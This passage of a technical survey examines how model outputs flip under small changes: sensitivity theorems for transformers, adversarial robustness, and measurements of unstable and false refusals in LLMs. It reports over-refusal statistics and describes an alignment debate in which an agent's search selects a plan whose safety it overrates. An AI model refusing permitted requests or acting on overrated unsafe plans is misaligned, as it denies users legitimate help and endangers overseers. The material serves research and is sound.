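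Almeida Felicio found that this near-equality also holds for next tokens, where there are many options. The measure of change is total variation, half the sum of the absolute changes in all the options' probabilities. With two options, it equals the size of the change in either one's probability. The ratio of the flip rate to the average total variation was typically 1.05, and for 95 percent of the altered copies the ratio was between 0.89 and 1.29.

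Total variation also gives an exact guarantee, similar to the one for logits. Almeida Felicio proves that, for any language model, a token that leads by 40 percentage points can lose first place only if the total variation is at least 20 points.

However, the near-equality fails when the shifts depend on the scores. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) reports a similar test on a small model that chooses from a fixed list of options. The median ratio of the flip rate to the average total variation was 0.92 after rounding the model's weights, but 0.07 after deleting whole layers. Deleting layers changed the probabilities a great deal, mostly by changing their scale, but did not change most decisions. For example, halving every score moves 4 to 2 and −0.1 to −0.05, so the shifts can be large even though no score crosses the threshold.

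### Flips under rewording

Those tests changed the models while keeping the inputs the same. *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) covers changes in the wording of the input. A model answered 78.7 percent of questions about medical images correctly but changed its answer on 74 percent of them when they were paraphrased. Targeted fine-tuning reduced the number of changed answers to 114 out of 861.

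For a yes-or-no answer, entropy is highest when the two options are equally probable, so high entropy means a small margin. About 82 percent of the time, a question whose answer flipped had higher entropy than one whose answer didn't. Excluding paraphrases that altered the meaning hardly changed this figure. Setting aside the 20 percent of questions with the highest entropy cut the flip rate from 12.1 to 5.7 percent. A small margin is a useful warning, but more than a third of the flips came from the other 80 percent of questions.

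*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) found much less effect from wording. Three leading models chose between two options in clinical cases involving conflicting values. When the researchers repeated the same wording, an average of 3 percent of decisions differed from the majority decision for that case. With paraphrases, the average stayed below 9 percent at all five levels of rewording, and the difference from 3 percent was not statistically significant. Reversing the values at stake changed the decisions far more often.

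By the formula, either few of these cases were near the threshold or the paraphrases barely shifted the scores, and we can't tell which from the flip rate alone. The researchers also excluded cases in which repeated runs split evenly. Those are the cases nearest the boundary, so the result may understate how often paraphrases matter there.

### Sensitivity: counting the changes that matter

The flip-rate formula treats an input as a single score. If the input is a string of 0s and 1s, we can instead count the positions where changing that bit alone changes the output. This count is the function's sensitivity at that string, and its average over all strings of the same length is the average sensitivity. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) describes sensitivity as an analog of smoothness for continuous functions.

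Three simple functions show how much it can vary. The figures are for strings of 101 bits.

| Function | What determines the output | Average sensitivity | Share of strings with zero sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARITY | Whether the number of 1s is even or odd | 101 | 0% |
| MAJORITY | Whether 1s outnumber 0s | about 8 | about 84% |
| FIRST | The first bit | 1 | 0% |

Flipping one bit of a 101-bit string can change the output of MAJORITY only when the string has 50 or 51 ones. About 7.9 percent of strings have 50 ones and another 7.9 percent have 51, for a total of about 16 percent. Each of these strings has a sensitivity of 51, because flipping any of the 51 bits in the majority reverses the result.

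The flip-rate formula is nearly exact here. Changing a random bit moves the number of 1s by one, and the density of strings at the threshold is about 7.9 percent per unit, so the predicted flip rate is 7.9 percent. The exact rate is 16 percent times 51/101, or about 8.0 percent. The share of strings that are one flip from a different answer shrinks as strings get longer, and at 1,001 bits it is only about 5 percent.

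Each function has a counterpart in ordinary text. Weighing many clues about a user's intent resembles MAJORITY. Reading an instruction whose meaning depends on whether its first word is "don't" resembles FIRST. Working out whether a database is write-protected from a log in which each entry either toggles the protection or leaves it alone resembles PARITY. An AI agent that misses a single toggle will be wrong about whether the database is protected.

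### Why transformers find sensitive functions hard

Transformers can compute PARITY in principle. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) proves that one layer is not enough, because the average sensitivity of a one-layer transformer can grow only slightly faster than the square root of the input length. The paper also constructs a four-layer transformer that computes PARITY with standard soft attention. But researchers have repeatedly found that transformers trained on PARITY struggle to learn it or fail on strings longer than those in training.

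*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) traces the difficulty to the weights. When attention averages over n tokens, changing one token typically moves the average by about 1/n. The model has to magnify this change enormously to completely reverse its output. The normalization step divides a token's numbers by their standard deviation, so it can provide that magnification if the standard deviation is close to zero. Keeping it that small requires a delicate balance among the weights, which a tiny random change in them usually upsets.

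Their theorem makes this precise for a network that is wide compared with its depth and whose outputs are −1 and 1. On sufficiently long inputs, a tiny random change in the weights changes the output by an average squared amount of at least

(average sensitivity)/n,

apart from a correction that shrinks rapidly as the network gets wider. For PARITY this is 1, as large as if the altered model output 0 for every string. For FIRST it is 1/n and for MAJORITY about 0.8/√n, and both approach zero as inputs get longer. Transformers that compute highly sensitive functions are therefore brittle in their parameters, while those that compute MAJORITY or FIRST need not be.

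Hahn and Rofin also trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits. Brittleness increased steadily with length for PARITY, but was orders of magnitude lower and grew little for the other functions. In another experiment, they trained models on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible 10-bit strings, labeled by a random function, and then had the models label all the strings. The models tended to give neighboring strings the same label even when the correct labels differed, so the learned functions were less sensitive than the true ones, especially when there were few training examples.

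### Two theorems that differ over FIRST

Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, look at the number of strings with zero sensitivity instead of the average sensitivity. They prove that a transformer with random weights will, with probability 1, have at least

N^((D − 1)/(2L) − 5)

such strings once the length N is large enough, where D is the width of the network and L its number of layers. Functions with fewer zero-sensitivity strings than this therefore occupy a vanishing part of parameter space, with a volume of exactly zero. By comparison, a function chosen at random from all possible ones has about a 37 percent chance of having no zero-sensitivity strings at all.

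This theorem excludes PARITY but not MAJORITY, which has exponentially many zero-sensitivity strings. It also excludes FIRST, where changing the first bit always changes the output. Hahn and Rofin's theorem raises no obstacle to FIRST, because FIRST has an average sensitivity of only 1.

The two theorems are compatible. To compute FIRST, a transformer has to attend to one token among n. Suppose the first token has an attention score of 5 and the others have a score of 0. The first token receives 60 percent of the attention among 100 tokens but only 1.5 percent among 10,000. Keeping its share constant requires a score that grows with the logarithm of the length. Hahn and Rofin allow for this growth in the first layer, whereas Kövér and colleagues require one set of weights to work at every length and count a string as correctly classified only if its score clears a fixed margin.

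In practice, transformers learn FIRST easily. In Kövér and colleagues' experiments with strings of 100 bits, every model trained on FIRST or MAJORITY learned the function perfectly, while models trained on PARITY did not reach the right pattern of sensitivities. The researchers attribute the success with FIRST to the strings being too short for their theorem, which applies only beyond some unspecified length. For a network with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, the size of a small chatbot, the formula gives about N⁵⁹ zero-sensitivity strings of length N. That is more than the total number of strings when N is below about 535, so the theorem can't apply to strings that short.

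### From bit strings to prompts

Both theorems are about simplified transformers that read a string of bits and return a single output. Hahn and Rofin note that their results cover encoders, in which every token can draw on every other. They leave open whether the same limits apply to chatbots, where each token draws only on earlier ones. The averages also weight every string equally, while real prompts are a tiny, highly patterned subset of possible texts.

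Neither theorem describes training. Kövér and colleagues call functions with too few zero-sensitivity strings "provably unlearnable", but their proof concerns randomly drawn weights. They cite work that links how well a trained network generalizes with the volume of parameter space that fits the target function. This makes it plausible that training has the same bias, and their experiments support this, but that doesn't prove that training could never reach such a function.

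A scratchpad, where a model writes intermediate steps before its answer, removes much of the difficulty. To compute PARITY, the model can write down whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd, and update this after each bit. Each update depends only on the previous result and the next bit, so its sensitivity doesn't grow with the length of the string. Hahn and Rofin prove this for a broad class of step-by-step procedures. When they trained a model to compute PARITY this way, its brittleness stayed low even for strings of around 300 bits.

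The whole task remains just as sensitive, however, and a wrong step becomes more likely as the number of steps grows, just as a long reply is more likely to change than a short one. Reasoning models can therefore handle rules that a model answering at once could not, but each step must still be very reliable.

### Small margins and many tokens

The theory's third prediction, after those about rare distinctions and hidden facts, is that flips under rewording will be concentrated among prompts with small margins. This follows partly from arithmetic, because a shift in the score can reverse a decision only if it is at least as large as the margin. The prediction also depends on a claim that could turn out to be false, that most valid rewordings shift the score by similar, modest amounts. If they do, a model that refuses one wording 55 percent of the time is much more likely to change its response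 to a paraphrase than one that refuses 99 percent of the time. To test this, researchers can measure the margin on one wording and count the flips on others. The prediction would fail if responses with large margins flipped as often as those with small ones.

A fourth prediction is that models will learn rules badly when the right behavior depends on many separate tokens, and that they will often err by failing to react when one of those tokens changes. An agent that reads a log of a database's protection being turned on and off might still treat the database as unprotected after an entry that turns protection on. As with the model that refuses every beekeeper, paraphrase tests wouldn't detect this error, so researchers would have to change one relevant entry at a time and check whether the behavior changes when it should.

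Extra training examples may fix failures on rare distinctions, but they should help much less if the difficulty comes from the number of toggles. In that case, letting the model write down the state after each entry should help more. The prediction would be wrong for forty toggles if a model that answered immediately were as reliable with forty as with two.

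## How this differs from the study of adversarial examples

Much of the research on sudden changes in a model's output concerns adversarial examples. Typically, someone alters a photograph of a cat too slightly for a person to notice, and an image classifier labels it an aeroplane. Researchers usually ask whether any small change could make a model fail. To know how a chatbot treats ordinary users, we have to ask how often the changes they actually make to their prompts alter its response. A model can do well on one test and badly on the other.

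### Worst changes and typical changes

The usual measure of vulnerability to adversarial examples is robust error. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, define it for a classifier f as

robust error = average over (x, y) of max { [f(x + Δ) ≠ y] : ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε },

where x is an input, y its correct label and Δ a change of size at most ε. The square bracket equals 1 if the label is wrong and 0 if it is right. An input therefore counts as a failure if even one harmful change exists within distance ε, however unlikely anyone is to make it by accident. The flip rate under valid changes is

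flip rate = average over valid pairs (x, x′) of [f(x) ≠ f(x′)],

where each pair counts in proportion to how often users would produce it.

| | Adversarial examples | Valid changes |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the change | An attacker, or a search for the most harmful change | Users, through ordinary differences in wording |
| Which inputs count | Everything within a small distance of a real input, realistic or not | Inputs from ordinary use, even if they are far apart |
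| What researchers measure | The share of inputs with at least one harmful change nearby | How often or how much the output changes |
| Usual remedy | Training on the most harmful changes, or proving that none exists within a certain distance | More examples of rare distinctions, more information about the user, or rules that don't depend on hidden facts |

Suppose researchers test two chatbots on 1,000 requests, with 20 paraphrases of each. Chatbot A changes its response for one paraphrase of each request. Chatbot B changes its response for ten paraphrases each of 100 requests and for none of the other 900. Both have a flip rate of 5 percent across all paraphrases. But someone who can try every paraphrase will change A's response to every request and B's response to only a tenth of them.

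If every valid change were smaller than ε, a low robust error would guarantee a low flip rate. Paraphrases usually change a prompt by much more than ε, so a model can keep the same response under every change smaller than ε and still respond differently to two ordinary wordings of the same request.

Hadamard's continuity condition is closer to robust error than to a flip rate in that it covers every sufficiently small change, not just typical ones. But how small is sufficient can depend on the input, while robust error fixes ε in advance. A model whose scores are continuous can therefore have a robust error of 100 percent. Unlike the study of adversarial examples, the study of valid changes covers only inputs from ordinary use and measures how often and how much the output changes there.

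### Random noise rarely finds the worst change

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, show that a network can be stable under large random changes to an image but not under small targeted ones. They trained networks to tell two kinds of small photograph apart, such as aeroplanes and cats. A typical network classified about 96 percent of test images correctly, but a tiny targeted change could cause an error on about 90 percent of them. The researchers also tried 2,000 random changes on each vulnerable image, up to five times as large as the targeted change, and for 97 percent of these images none caused an error. When the random changes could be up to ten times as large, at least one caused an error for 41 percent of the images. On larger photographs from ImageNet, that figure was 2.5 percent for a standard network.

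The explanation is geometric. Only the part of a change that points toward the decision boundary helps to cross it. A random change spreads its length over all the dimensions of the input, of which these small photographs have 3,072, so the part pointing in any one direction is typically about 1/55 of the total. Sutton and colleagues prove that if the boundary is flat and lies at a distance ε, a random change of size up to δ crosses it with probability at most

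½ (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2),

where n is the number of dimensions. For n = 3,072 and δ = 10ε, this is about one in 10 million. Two thousand attempts should then almost never succeed, yet they did for 41 percent of the images. Either the real boundaries curve or the targeted changes were not the smallest possible.

They also prove that a classifier can be accurate and steady under random noise, yet vulnerable to small, chosen changes at almost every point. For example, two classes of points might be spread evenly through balls of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions, with the centers 0.2 apart and a flat boundary halfway between them. The balls overlap, but almost all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies close to any plane through its center. Nearly every point is therefore on the correct side of the boundary and about 0.1 from it, and the classifier is wrong about at most one point in 10 million. A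 change of 0.2 in the right direction can flip the classification of all but one point in 10 million, while a random change of up to 0.2 flips at most about one in 44,000.

This gap depends on the distance between the data and the boundary. Sutton and colleagues describe another case, in which typical points get closer to the boundary as the number of dimensions grows. The chance that a random change flips the label then stays fixed, so testing with random noise would reveal the problem.

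A paraphrase changes features of a prompt that the model learned to detect, such as the choice of verb or the formality of the tone. These changes may move the prompt toward the decision boundary much more directly than random noise does, though less directly than the worst possible change. Evans and colleagues tested random shifts of prompt embeddings, so their results are weak evidence about paraphrases as well as attacks.

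### Adversarial examples as ordinary errors

Some researchers have argued that adversarial examples are the same errors that models make on imperfect inputs. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, start with a flat boundary. If Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each dimension causes errors at a rate μ, the distance from the original image to the nearest error is

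−σ Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹(μ) is the number that a standard bell-curve variable falls below with probability μ. For σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1 percent, the distance is 0.23. In 3,072 dimensions, the typical length of the noise is 5.5, about 24 times as far. This agrees with the results of Sutton and colleagues, whose random changes were at most ten times as large as the targeted ones and so should rarely have found an error.

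Ford and colleagues tested several image classifiers and found that the nearest errors mostly lay about where this formula predicts. They conclude that adversarial examples can be explained without assuming anything strange about the boundary. A theorem about Gaussian noise supports this conclusion. For any classifier with an error rate μ below one half, whatever the shape of its boundary, at least half of the noisy images lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. Moving errors further than this from most noisy images requires reducing the error rate in noise.

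*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018) separates realistic failures from unrealistic ones. Realistic images occupy a small part of the space of possible images, which the researchers call the manifold. For example, speckling the plain background of a handwritten letter takes the image off the manifold. Stutz and colleagues found that ordinary adversarial examples leave the manifold at almost a right angle. They also found adversarial examples on the manifold, such as letters with a slightly different slant or thickness, and showed that a model's resistance to these is essentially its ability to generalize. More training data improved resistance to these realistic examples but had little effect on resistance to ordinary ones.

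In this research, adversarial examples on the manifold are the closest counterpart to failures on valid inputs, although Stutz and colleagues still searched for the worst ones. If the same holds for language models, more varied training examples could make a chatbot respond more consistently to reworded prompts without making it any harder to attack. Progress on one problem would then not be evidence of progress on the other.

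Later results complicate the link with noise. Ford and colleagues found that adding noise to the training images moved the nearest errors further away on average. Sutton and colleagues found that it greatly reduced accuracy and hardly reduced the share of images on which a targeted change could fool the model. These findings are compatible because errors can move further away and still be within an attacker's reach.

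### Models that fail to change

An output that stays the same when it should change is also an error, called excessive invariance. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) produced sets of images that looked entirely different to people but received exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 categories from a competitive image classifier. They attribute this partly to the standard training objective, which rewards a network for predicting the label but not for using everything in the image that bears on it. Once a few features predict the label well, training does little to make the network learn the rest.

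Training for robustness can make this worse. Tramèr and colleagues studied a classifier of handwritten digits. For 87 percent of test images, its answer was correct and provably would stay the same if every pixel changed by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. But changes of this size can turn one digit into another. The researchers made such changes by hand to 100 images, and people saw a different digit in 88 percent of them. The classifier agreed with people on only 12 percent of the altered images, because its answer stayed the same when the digit changed.

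The difficulty comes from the choice of distance. If ε is smaller than the smallest change that alters the correct label, the model may still mislabel inputs after larger changes that preserve the correct label. If ε is larger, the model has to keep the same label after some changes that alter the correct one. No value of ε avoids both errors when some change that alters the correct label is smaller than one that preserves it. A distance that always put inputs with the same label closer together than inputs with different labels would avoid the problem, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing one is as hard as the classification task. Given such a distance, one could label any input correctly by copying the label of its nearest labeled example.

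The same problem arises with text. A model that gave the same response to all prompts within three edits of each other would treat "take it with food" and "take it without food" alike.

### Stable networks that training misses

A stable and accurate network may exist even when training doesn't produce one. Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021), in *The Mathematics of Adversarial Attacks in AI*, prove this for some yes-or-no problems and for ReLU networks of any fixed size, given enough data. With high probability, the following are then all true:

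- Some network of the chosen size classifies all the training and test examples correctly.
- Every network of that size gives a wrong answer after a tiny change to some of those examples.
- A network of a different size is correct on all the examples and stays correct when they change slightly.

The proof relies on a misleading clue. Suppose each input consists of two numbers, u and v. The correct label depends only on u and alternates between 0 and 1 faster and faster as u approaches zero. In the data, v is exactly 0 whenever the label is 0 and a tiny positive number whenever it is 1. A small network can classify every example correctly by magnifying v and ignoring u.

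A tiny change to v removes the clue, and the network then has to rely on u. With v fixed, the output of a ReLU network is piecewise linear in u. A network with one hidden layer of 99 units has at most 100 linear pieces, so it can switch its answer at most 100 times. If the labels alternate more often than that, it must get some wrong. A larger network could follow every alternation, but it would also fail on a still larger dataset.

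In general, let M be the product of the hidden layers' widths, with 1 added to each width before multiplying. If the number of examples exceeds both C/p³ and C(qM)^(3/2) for some constant C, then at least q of them become unstable with probability above 1 − p. This result covers every network of the chosen size, so the instability can't be avoided by changing the training objective or by adversarial training, which trains a model on the most harmful changes to its inputs.

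Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić prove that some problems have this property, but the problems in their proof are artificial. The theorem doesn't establish how common such problems are, and it doesn't cover transformers. It therefore doesn't establish why deep learning is unstable, though they present it as an explanation. A developer can also avoid the instability by enlarging the network as the data grow. Even the stable network is guaranteed to be stable only within a distance that shrinks by a factor of 10,000 when the number of examples grows tenfold.

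The harmful change also takes the input outside the data. As long as the label can still be read from v, a network that relies on v makes no mistakes, and its flip rate on ordinary inputs can be zero. Similarly, an AI agent might recognize test databases by a stray space at the end of their names. It would work correctly until a software update removed the space. Testing the agent on ordinary inputs would miss this weakness, but searching for the worst small change could find it.

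A follow-up paper, *The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning* (Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues, 2023), constructs problems where an unstable network and a stable one have the same architecture, so size is not the obstacle to stability. Both networks classify all the data correctly, and their weights can be arbitrarily close. For nearly half the data, almost any tiny change to the input flips the unstable network's answer. With 20 input dimensions, a random change to one of these inputs fails to flip the answer less than once in a million tries. Random noise would therefore reveal the instability at once, because the unstable network's boundary runs exactly through the data.

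In these problems, the stable and unstable networks have the same training error. Limiting the size of the weights or the Lipschitz constant of the network's scores doesn't reliably rule out the unstable one, because a small score can still cross the threshold. The training problem therefore fails Hadamard's uniqueness condition, which matters for safety because the two solutions behave very differently close to the data. These problems are artificial too, so we can't infer from them how often ordinary training picks the unstable solution.

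### How many parameters stability takes

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove that a smooth fit can take far more parameters than a fit alone. Suppose a model has p parameters and trains on n examples, each consisting of d numbers, with labels that contain some noise. If the model fits these labels more closely than the noise should allow, its Lipschitz constant is at least about

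√(nd/p),

apart from logarithmic terms and a factor that depends on the noise and the closeness of the fit. About n parameters are usually enough to fit n labels, but the bound is then √d. To keep the Lipschitz constant from growing with d, the model needs about nd parameters. For the 60,000 images of handwritten digits in the MNIST collection, which have 784 pixels each, n is 60,000 and nd is 47 million.

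The proof counts functions and assumes isoperimetry, meaning that a smooth function's value at a typical input is rarely far from its average. Such a function can't be close to 1 on one large share of the inputs and close to −1 on another. If the labels are random, a given function with Lipschitz constant L therefore fits all n of them with probability at most about e^(−nd/L²). A family with p parameters contains roughly e^p noticeably different functions. For one of them to fit, p must be at least about nd/L², and solving for L gives the bound.

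Isoperimetry holds for points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere but may not hold for real data. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) shows that about n parameters may be enough for other kinds of data. More, Das and colleagues (2026) recall in *Does Order Matter* that a weaker bound, n^(1/d), holds for any distribution. With 60,000 examples, this bound is 245 in two dimensions but only 1.01 in 784 dimensions, where it rules out almost nothing.

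Bubeck and Sellke also estimate, in a discussion they call highly speculative, that a robust classifier for ImageNet would need at least 10 to 100 billion parameters. At the time, networks trained to be robust on that task had between 100 million and 1 billion. The estimate depends on a guess about the effective dimension of photographs, which is much lower than the number of pixels.

More and colleagues connect the law to performance on new data. Let σ² be the noise in the labels, R the average squared error on the training examples and ρ the size of the allowed change to an input. The average worst-case error is at most (√R + Lρ)² on the training examples, but at least σ² on new data. If σ² = 0.04, R = 0.01 and Lρ = 0.05, the error is at most 0.0225 on the training examples and at least 0.04 on new data. A model that has memorized noise will therefore look more robust on its training data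 than it is.

The original law doesn't apply to models that return a label, because a function that jumps has no finite Lipschitz constant. Using the constant of the underlying score wouldn't help, since dividing every score by 1,000 makes the constant 1,000 times smaller without changing any decision. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) instead uses class stability, the average distance from an input to the nearest input with a different label. It proves that if a classifier from a finite collection fits its training data better than any member of the collection can do on new data, its class stability is at most about √(p/(nd)). Here p is the logarithm of the number of classifiers and plays the role of the number of parameters. With p close to n, class stability shrinks like 1/√d, and preventing that takes about nd parameters. The proof again assumes isoperimetry.

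For infinite collections, they prove a similar result about a stricter measure, the average size of the score divided by its Lipschitz constant. They also trained networks of different widths on MNIST digits and small photographs until each network classified at least 99 percent of its training examples correctly. Wider networks were more stable, and their stability rose with their accuracy on new images.

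Class stability combines the two approaches compared here. It averages over ordinary inputs, but for each one it measures the distance to the nearest input with a different label, whether or not a user would ever make that change. It also doesn't determine the flip rate. If half of the inputs are 2 units from the boundary and half are almost on it, the average distance is about 1, the same as if every input were 1 unit away. Small changes would flip many responses in the first case and none in the second.

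Von Berg and colleagues suggest that their result may help explain why large language models generalize well. But the theorem covers only models that fit their training data unusually closely, and a chatbot doesn't reproduce most of its training text. The theorem more plausibly applies to safety training on a limited set of examples. For 100,000 examples with an effective dimension of 1,000, nd would be 100 million, far below the billions of parameters in a typical chatbot. If that guess about the dimension is roughly right, a shortage of parameters is unlikely to explain fragile refusals. Having enough parameters also doesn't ensure stability, because the law gives only a necessary condition.

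### Odd pockets in learned functions

Stutz and colleagues recount an early explanation that attributed adversarial examples to "rare pockets" in the classification surface. Researchers have since proposed other explanations for adversarial images, but a similar idea has appeared in debates about AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend.

Pessimists in this debate expect training to produce a function that mostly does what its developers wanted but has odd exceptions near inputs that look typical. They doubt that any realistic amount of extra computing power would remove these exceptions. They also argue that a capable AI would find them without an attacker's help, because it searches through many options, and the ones that score best tend to be unusual. For example, suppose an agent has learned to badly overrate the safety of one plan in 10,000. A plan chosen at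 random is almost never one of these. But if the agent considers 10,000 plans, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one is overrated, and because the agent picks the plan that looks best, it may well choose that one.

Optimists reply that developers can keep training the system on the unusual inputs it actually produces. They suspect that classifying every altered image correctly takes a larger network and more data than classifying most of them correctly, and that adversarial training would work with both. They also argue that a safe system only has to stay well clear of catastrophic actions, and that it can do this by being overcautious about them, without matching a complicated boundary exactly.

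The law of robustness supports the optimists' view that a stable fit can require a larger model than an accurate one. But the constructions of Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues support the pessimists, because they show that a network can be large enough and fit all the data perfectly but still be unstable. Repeated training also can't fix a mistake that nobody can undo, and the optimists themselves regard rare catastrophic failures as the harder problem. Their proposal for a wide safety margin is more promising where such a margin is possible. An agent can refuse to delete any database without confirmation, but a chatbot can't keep a wide margin between a locksmith's question and a burglar's if the two are nearly identical.

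Another argument in the same debate is that an average score can't measure consistency. Imagine a test with two wordings of every question, and two models that each answer 90 percent of the prompts correctly. One model gets both wordings wrong for 10 percent of the questions, while the other gets exactly one wording wrong for 20 percent. Their flip rates are therefore 0 and 20 percent. Developers who need a system to act alike in similar situations, for example so that several copies of it can work together, have to measure consistency separately.

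A low flip rate is therefore not enough when an attacker, or the agent's own search, can seek out the exceptions. We then need to know how the system behaves on the worst input as well as the typical one. But a chatbot with a small robust error can still refuse a parent's ordinary question because it was worded differently from the training examples. Reducing robust error can even make the chatbot worse, because training it to respond alike to all nearby prompts would teach it to ignore the difference between an adult's dose and a toddler's.

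## Refusals under small changes of wording and settings

Refusals are a convenient test of the theory because the response is nearly binary, and researchers have collected thousands of requests that models might either answer or refuse. Repeating such a request shows whether it lies near the boundary between helping and declining. Rewording it, or adding a sentence about the user, shows how easily it crosses that boundary and whether this happens most often when the user's intent is unclear.

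### Repeating the same request

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. A seed is the number that starts the software's random draws, so a new seed usually gives a new reply. Another language model labeled each reply a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance.

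In the most detailed analysis, 83 percent of the replies from Llama 3.1 8B were refusals, yet 32 percent of the requests received more than one label across the 20 runs. Both can be true because one reply with a different label is enough to count a request among the 32 percent. A model that refuses a request 95 percent of the time has a 64 percent chance of giving at least one reply that isn't a refusal in 20 runs. By a stricter measure, 14 percent of the requests were unstable, meaning that the most common label covered fewer than 16 of the 20 replies. A single reply matched the majority label 92.5 percent of the time.

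Flips became more common as the temperature rose. A different judge gave mixed labels to 5.1 percent of requests at temperature 0 and 23.6 percent at temperature 1. Almost any model would show such a rise, since higher temperatures make replies more random. The flips at temperature 0 come from rounding errors and from the judge.

Larsen's experiment gives a rough estimate of how many requests lie near the boundary, but it doesn't measure how models respond to rewording, because Larsen changed only the settings. If the probability of refusal depends on the score as in the earlier example of random replies, a request that the model refuses 80 percent of the time has a margin of 1.4, and one refused 99 percent of the time has a margin of 4.6. About one in seven requests therefore had a margin below roughly 1.4, although pooling four temperatures and three labels makes this imprecise. The flip-rate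 formula also requires the size of the shift that a paraphrase causes, which Larsen did not measure.

Larsen sorted the requests by keyword and found that 89 percent of the 112 about copyrighted material were unstable, compared with 22 percent of those about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm. Larsen suggests that the cause is model uncertainty about whether reproducing copyrighted text counts as harm. That fits the prediction that flips are concentrated at small margins, but it is weak evidence about hidden facts, because the uncertainty is about the rule rather than the person asking.

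Models' responses tended to be less stable on requests they fulfilled more often, with rank correlations between −0.47 and −0.70. Part of this correlation follows from the definitions, because a request that the model refuses all 20 times has a compliance rate of zero and perfect stability.

### How the judge changes the count

The share of requests with mixed labels depends heavily on which model labels the replies and how. Larsen had both the original judge, Llama 3.1 70B, and Claude 3.5 Haiku label every reply, and also tried merging the labels.

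| Models and method of counting | Requests with mixed labels |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original judge | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Claude as judge | 27.3% |
| Two models, Claude as judge | 26.8% |
| The same two models, only replies on which both judges agree | 17.5% |
| Four models, Claude as judge, three labels | 24.9% |
| The same, counting partial answers as compliance | 17.8% |
| The same, counting partial answers as refusals | 11.4% |

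The two judges agreed on 89 percent of replies, but most replies were obvious refusals. Of the replies that Claude labeled full compliance, the original judge labeled 32 percent refusals. Keeping only the replies on which they agree is an imperfect correction because it also removes borderline replies, where real changes in the model's behavior are most likely. Fewer than half of the requests with mixed labels involved a change to or from full compliance (last row).

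A language model used as a judge has its own decision boundary and its own randomness in sampling. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical replies to each of 154 requests, but Claude, the judge, gave mixed labels to nine of these sets. For Llama 3.1 8B, this happened with only one set in 643.

Judge errors can reverse a result. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) tested how general instructions affect refusals of protein-design requests. One of their three judges labeled 58 percent of the replies it graded "non-responsive", although those replies were long technical answers. When the researchers counted that label as a refusal, telling DeepSeek R1 to decline anything risky seemed to lower its refusal rate from 93 to 77 percent. When they left that label out, the same instruction raised the rate from 15 to 31 percent.

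### Rewording harmless requests

In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) varied the wording instead of the settings. They took 2,000 requests from test sets of harmless prompts that look risky, generated five paraphrases of each, and kept about 10,000 prompts after filtering. They ran each prompt at temperature 0 and counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "can't".

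For each refused prompt, their software finds the five accepted prompts with the most similar sentence embeddings and scores how differently the model processes the refused prompt and each neighbor. The score gives 50 percent weight to the difference in perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts the text, 40 percent to the distance between token embeddings, and 10 percent to the difference in token probabilities. A prompt's confusion index is its average score over the five neighbors. The confusion rate is the share of refused prompts with an index of at least 0.75, and the confusion depth is the standard deviation of the index.

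| Model | False refusals | Average confusion index | Confusion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 62.2% | 0.749 | 50.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.65% | 0.737 | 40.9% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.66% | 0.670 | 0.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.81% | 0.695 | 6.1% |
| o3 | 8.15% | 0.743 | 29.7% |

Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B refuse equally often but have very different confusion rates. This can happen when one model refuses every wording of a few requests and another refuses only one wording of many requests. The earlier pair of models similarly had equal accuracy but unequal flip rates.

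The confusion rate is not a flip rate, because the neighbors can come from any accepted prompt, including paraphrases of a different request, and the index rises as the model processes them more differently. The 0.75 cutoff also exaggerates the contrast between the two models. Their average indexes differ by only 0.067, but the cutoff is close to Mistral's average and more than two standard deviations above Qwen's.

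Anonto and colleagues also conclude that Mistral 7B's confusion rate is highest when it refuses low-risk paraphrases. But the groups they compare differ in both risk and the number of characters the paraphrases share with the originals. Among close paraphrases with few shared characters, the confusion rate was 28 percent for high-risk prompts (5 of 18 refusals) and 27 percent for low-risk ones (3 of 11). These samples are too small to show whether risk affects the rate.

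Searching for stock phrases is also an unreliable way to find refusals. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, compared this method with the labels of two judges. Phrase matching gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8 percent, while the judges' labels gave 20.9 percent, because the model often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. For Claude Opus 5, which refuses more conversationally, phrase matching gave 7.0 percent and the judges' labels gave 11.5 percent.

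### Needless refusals in current models

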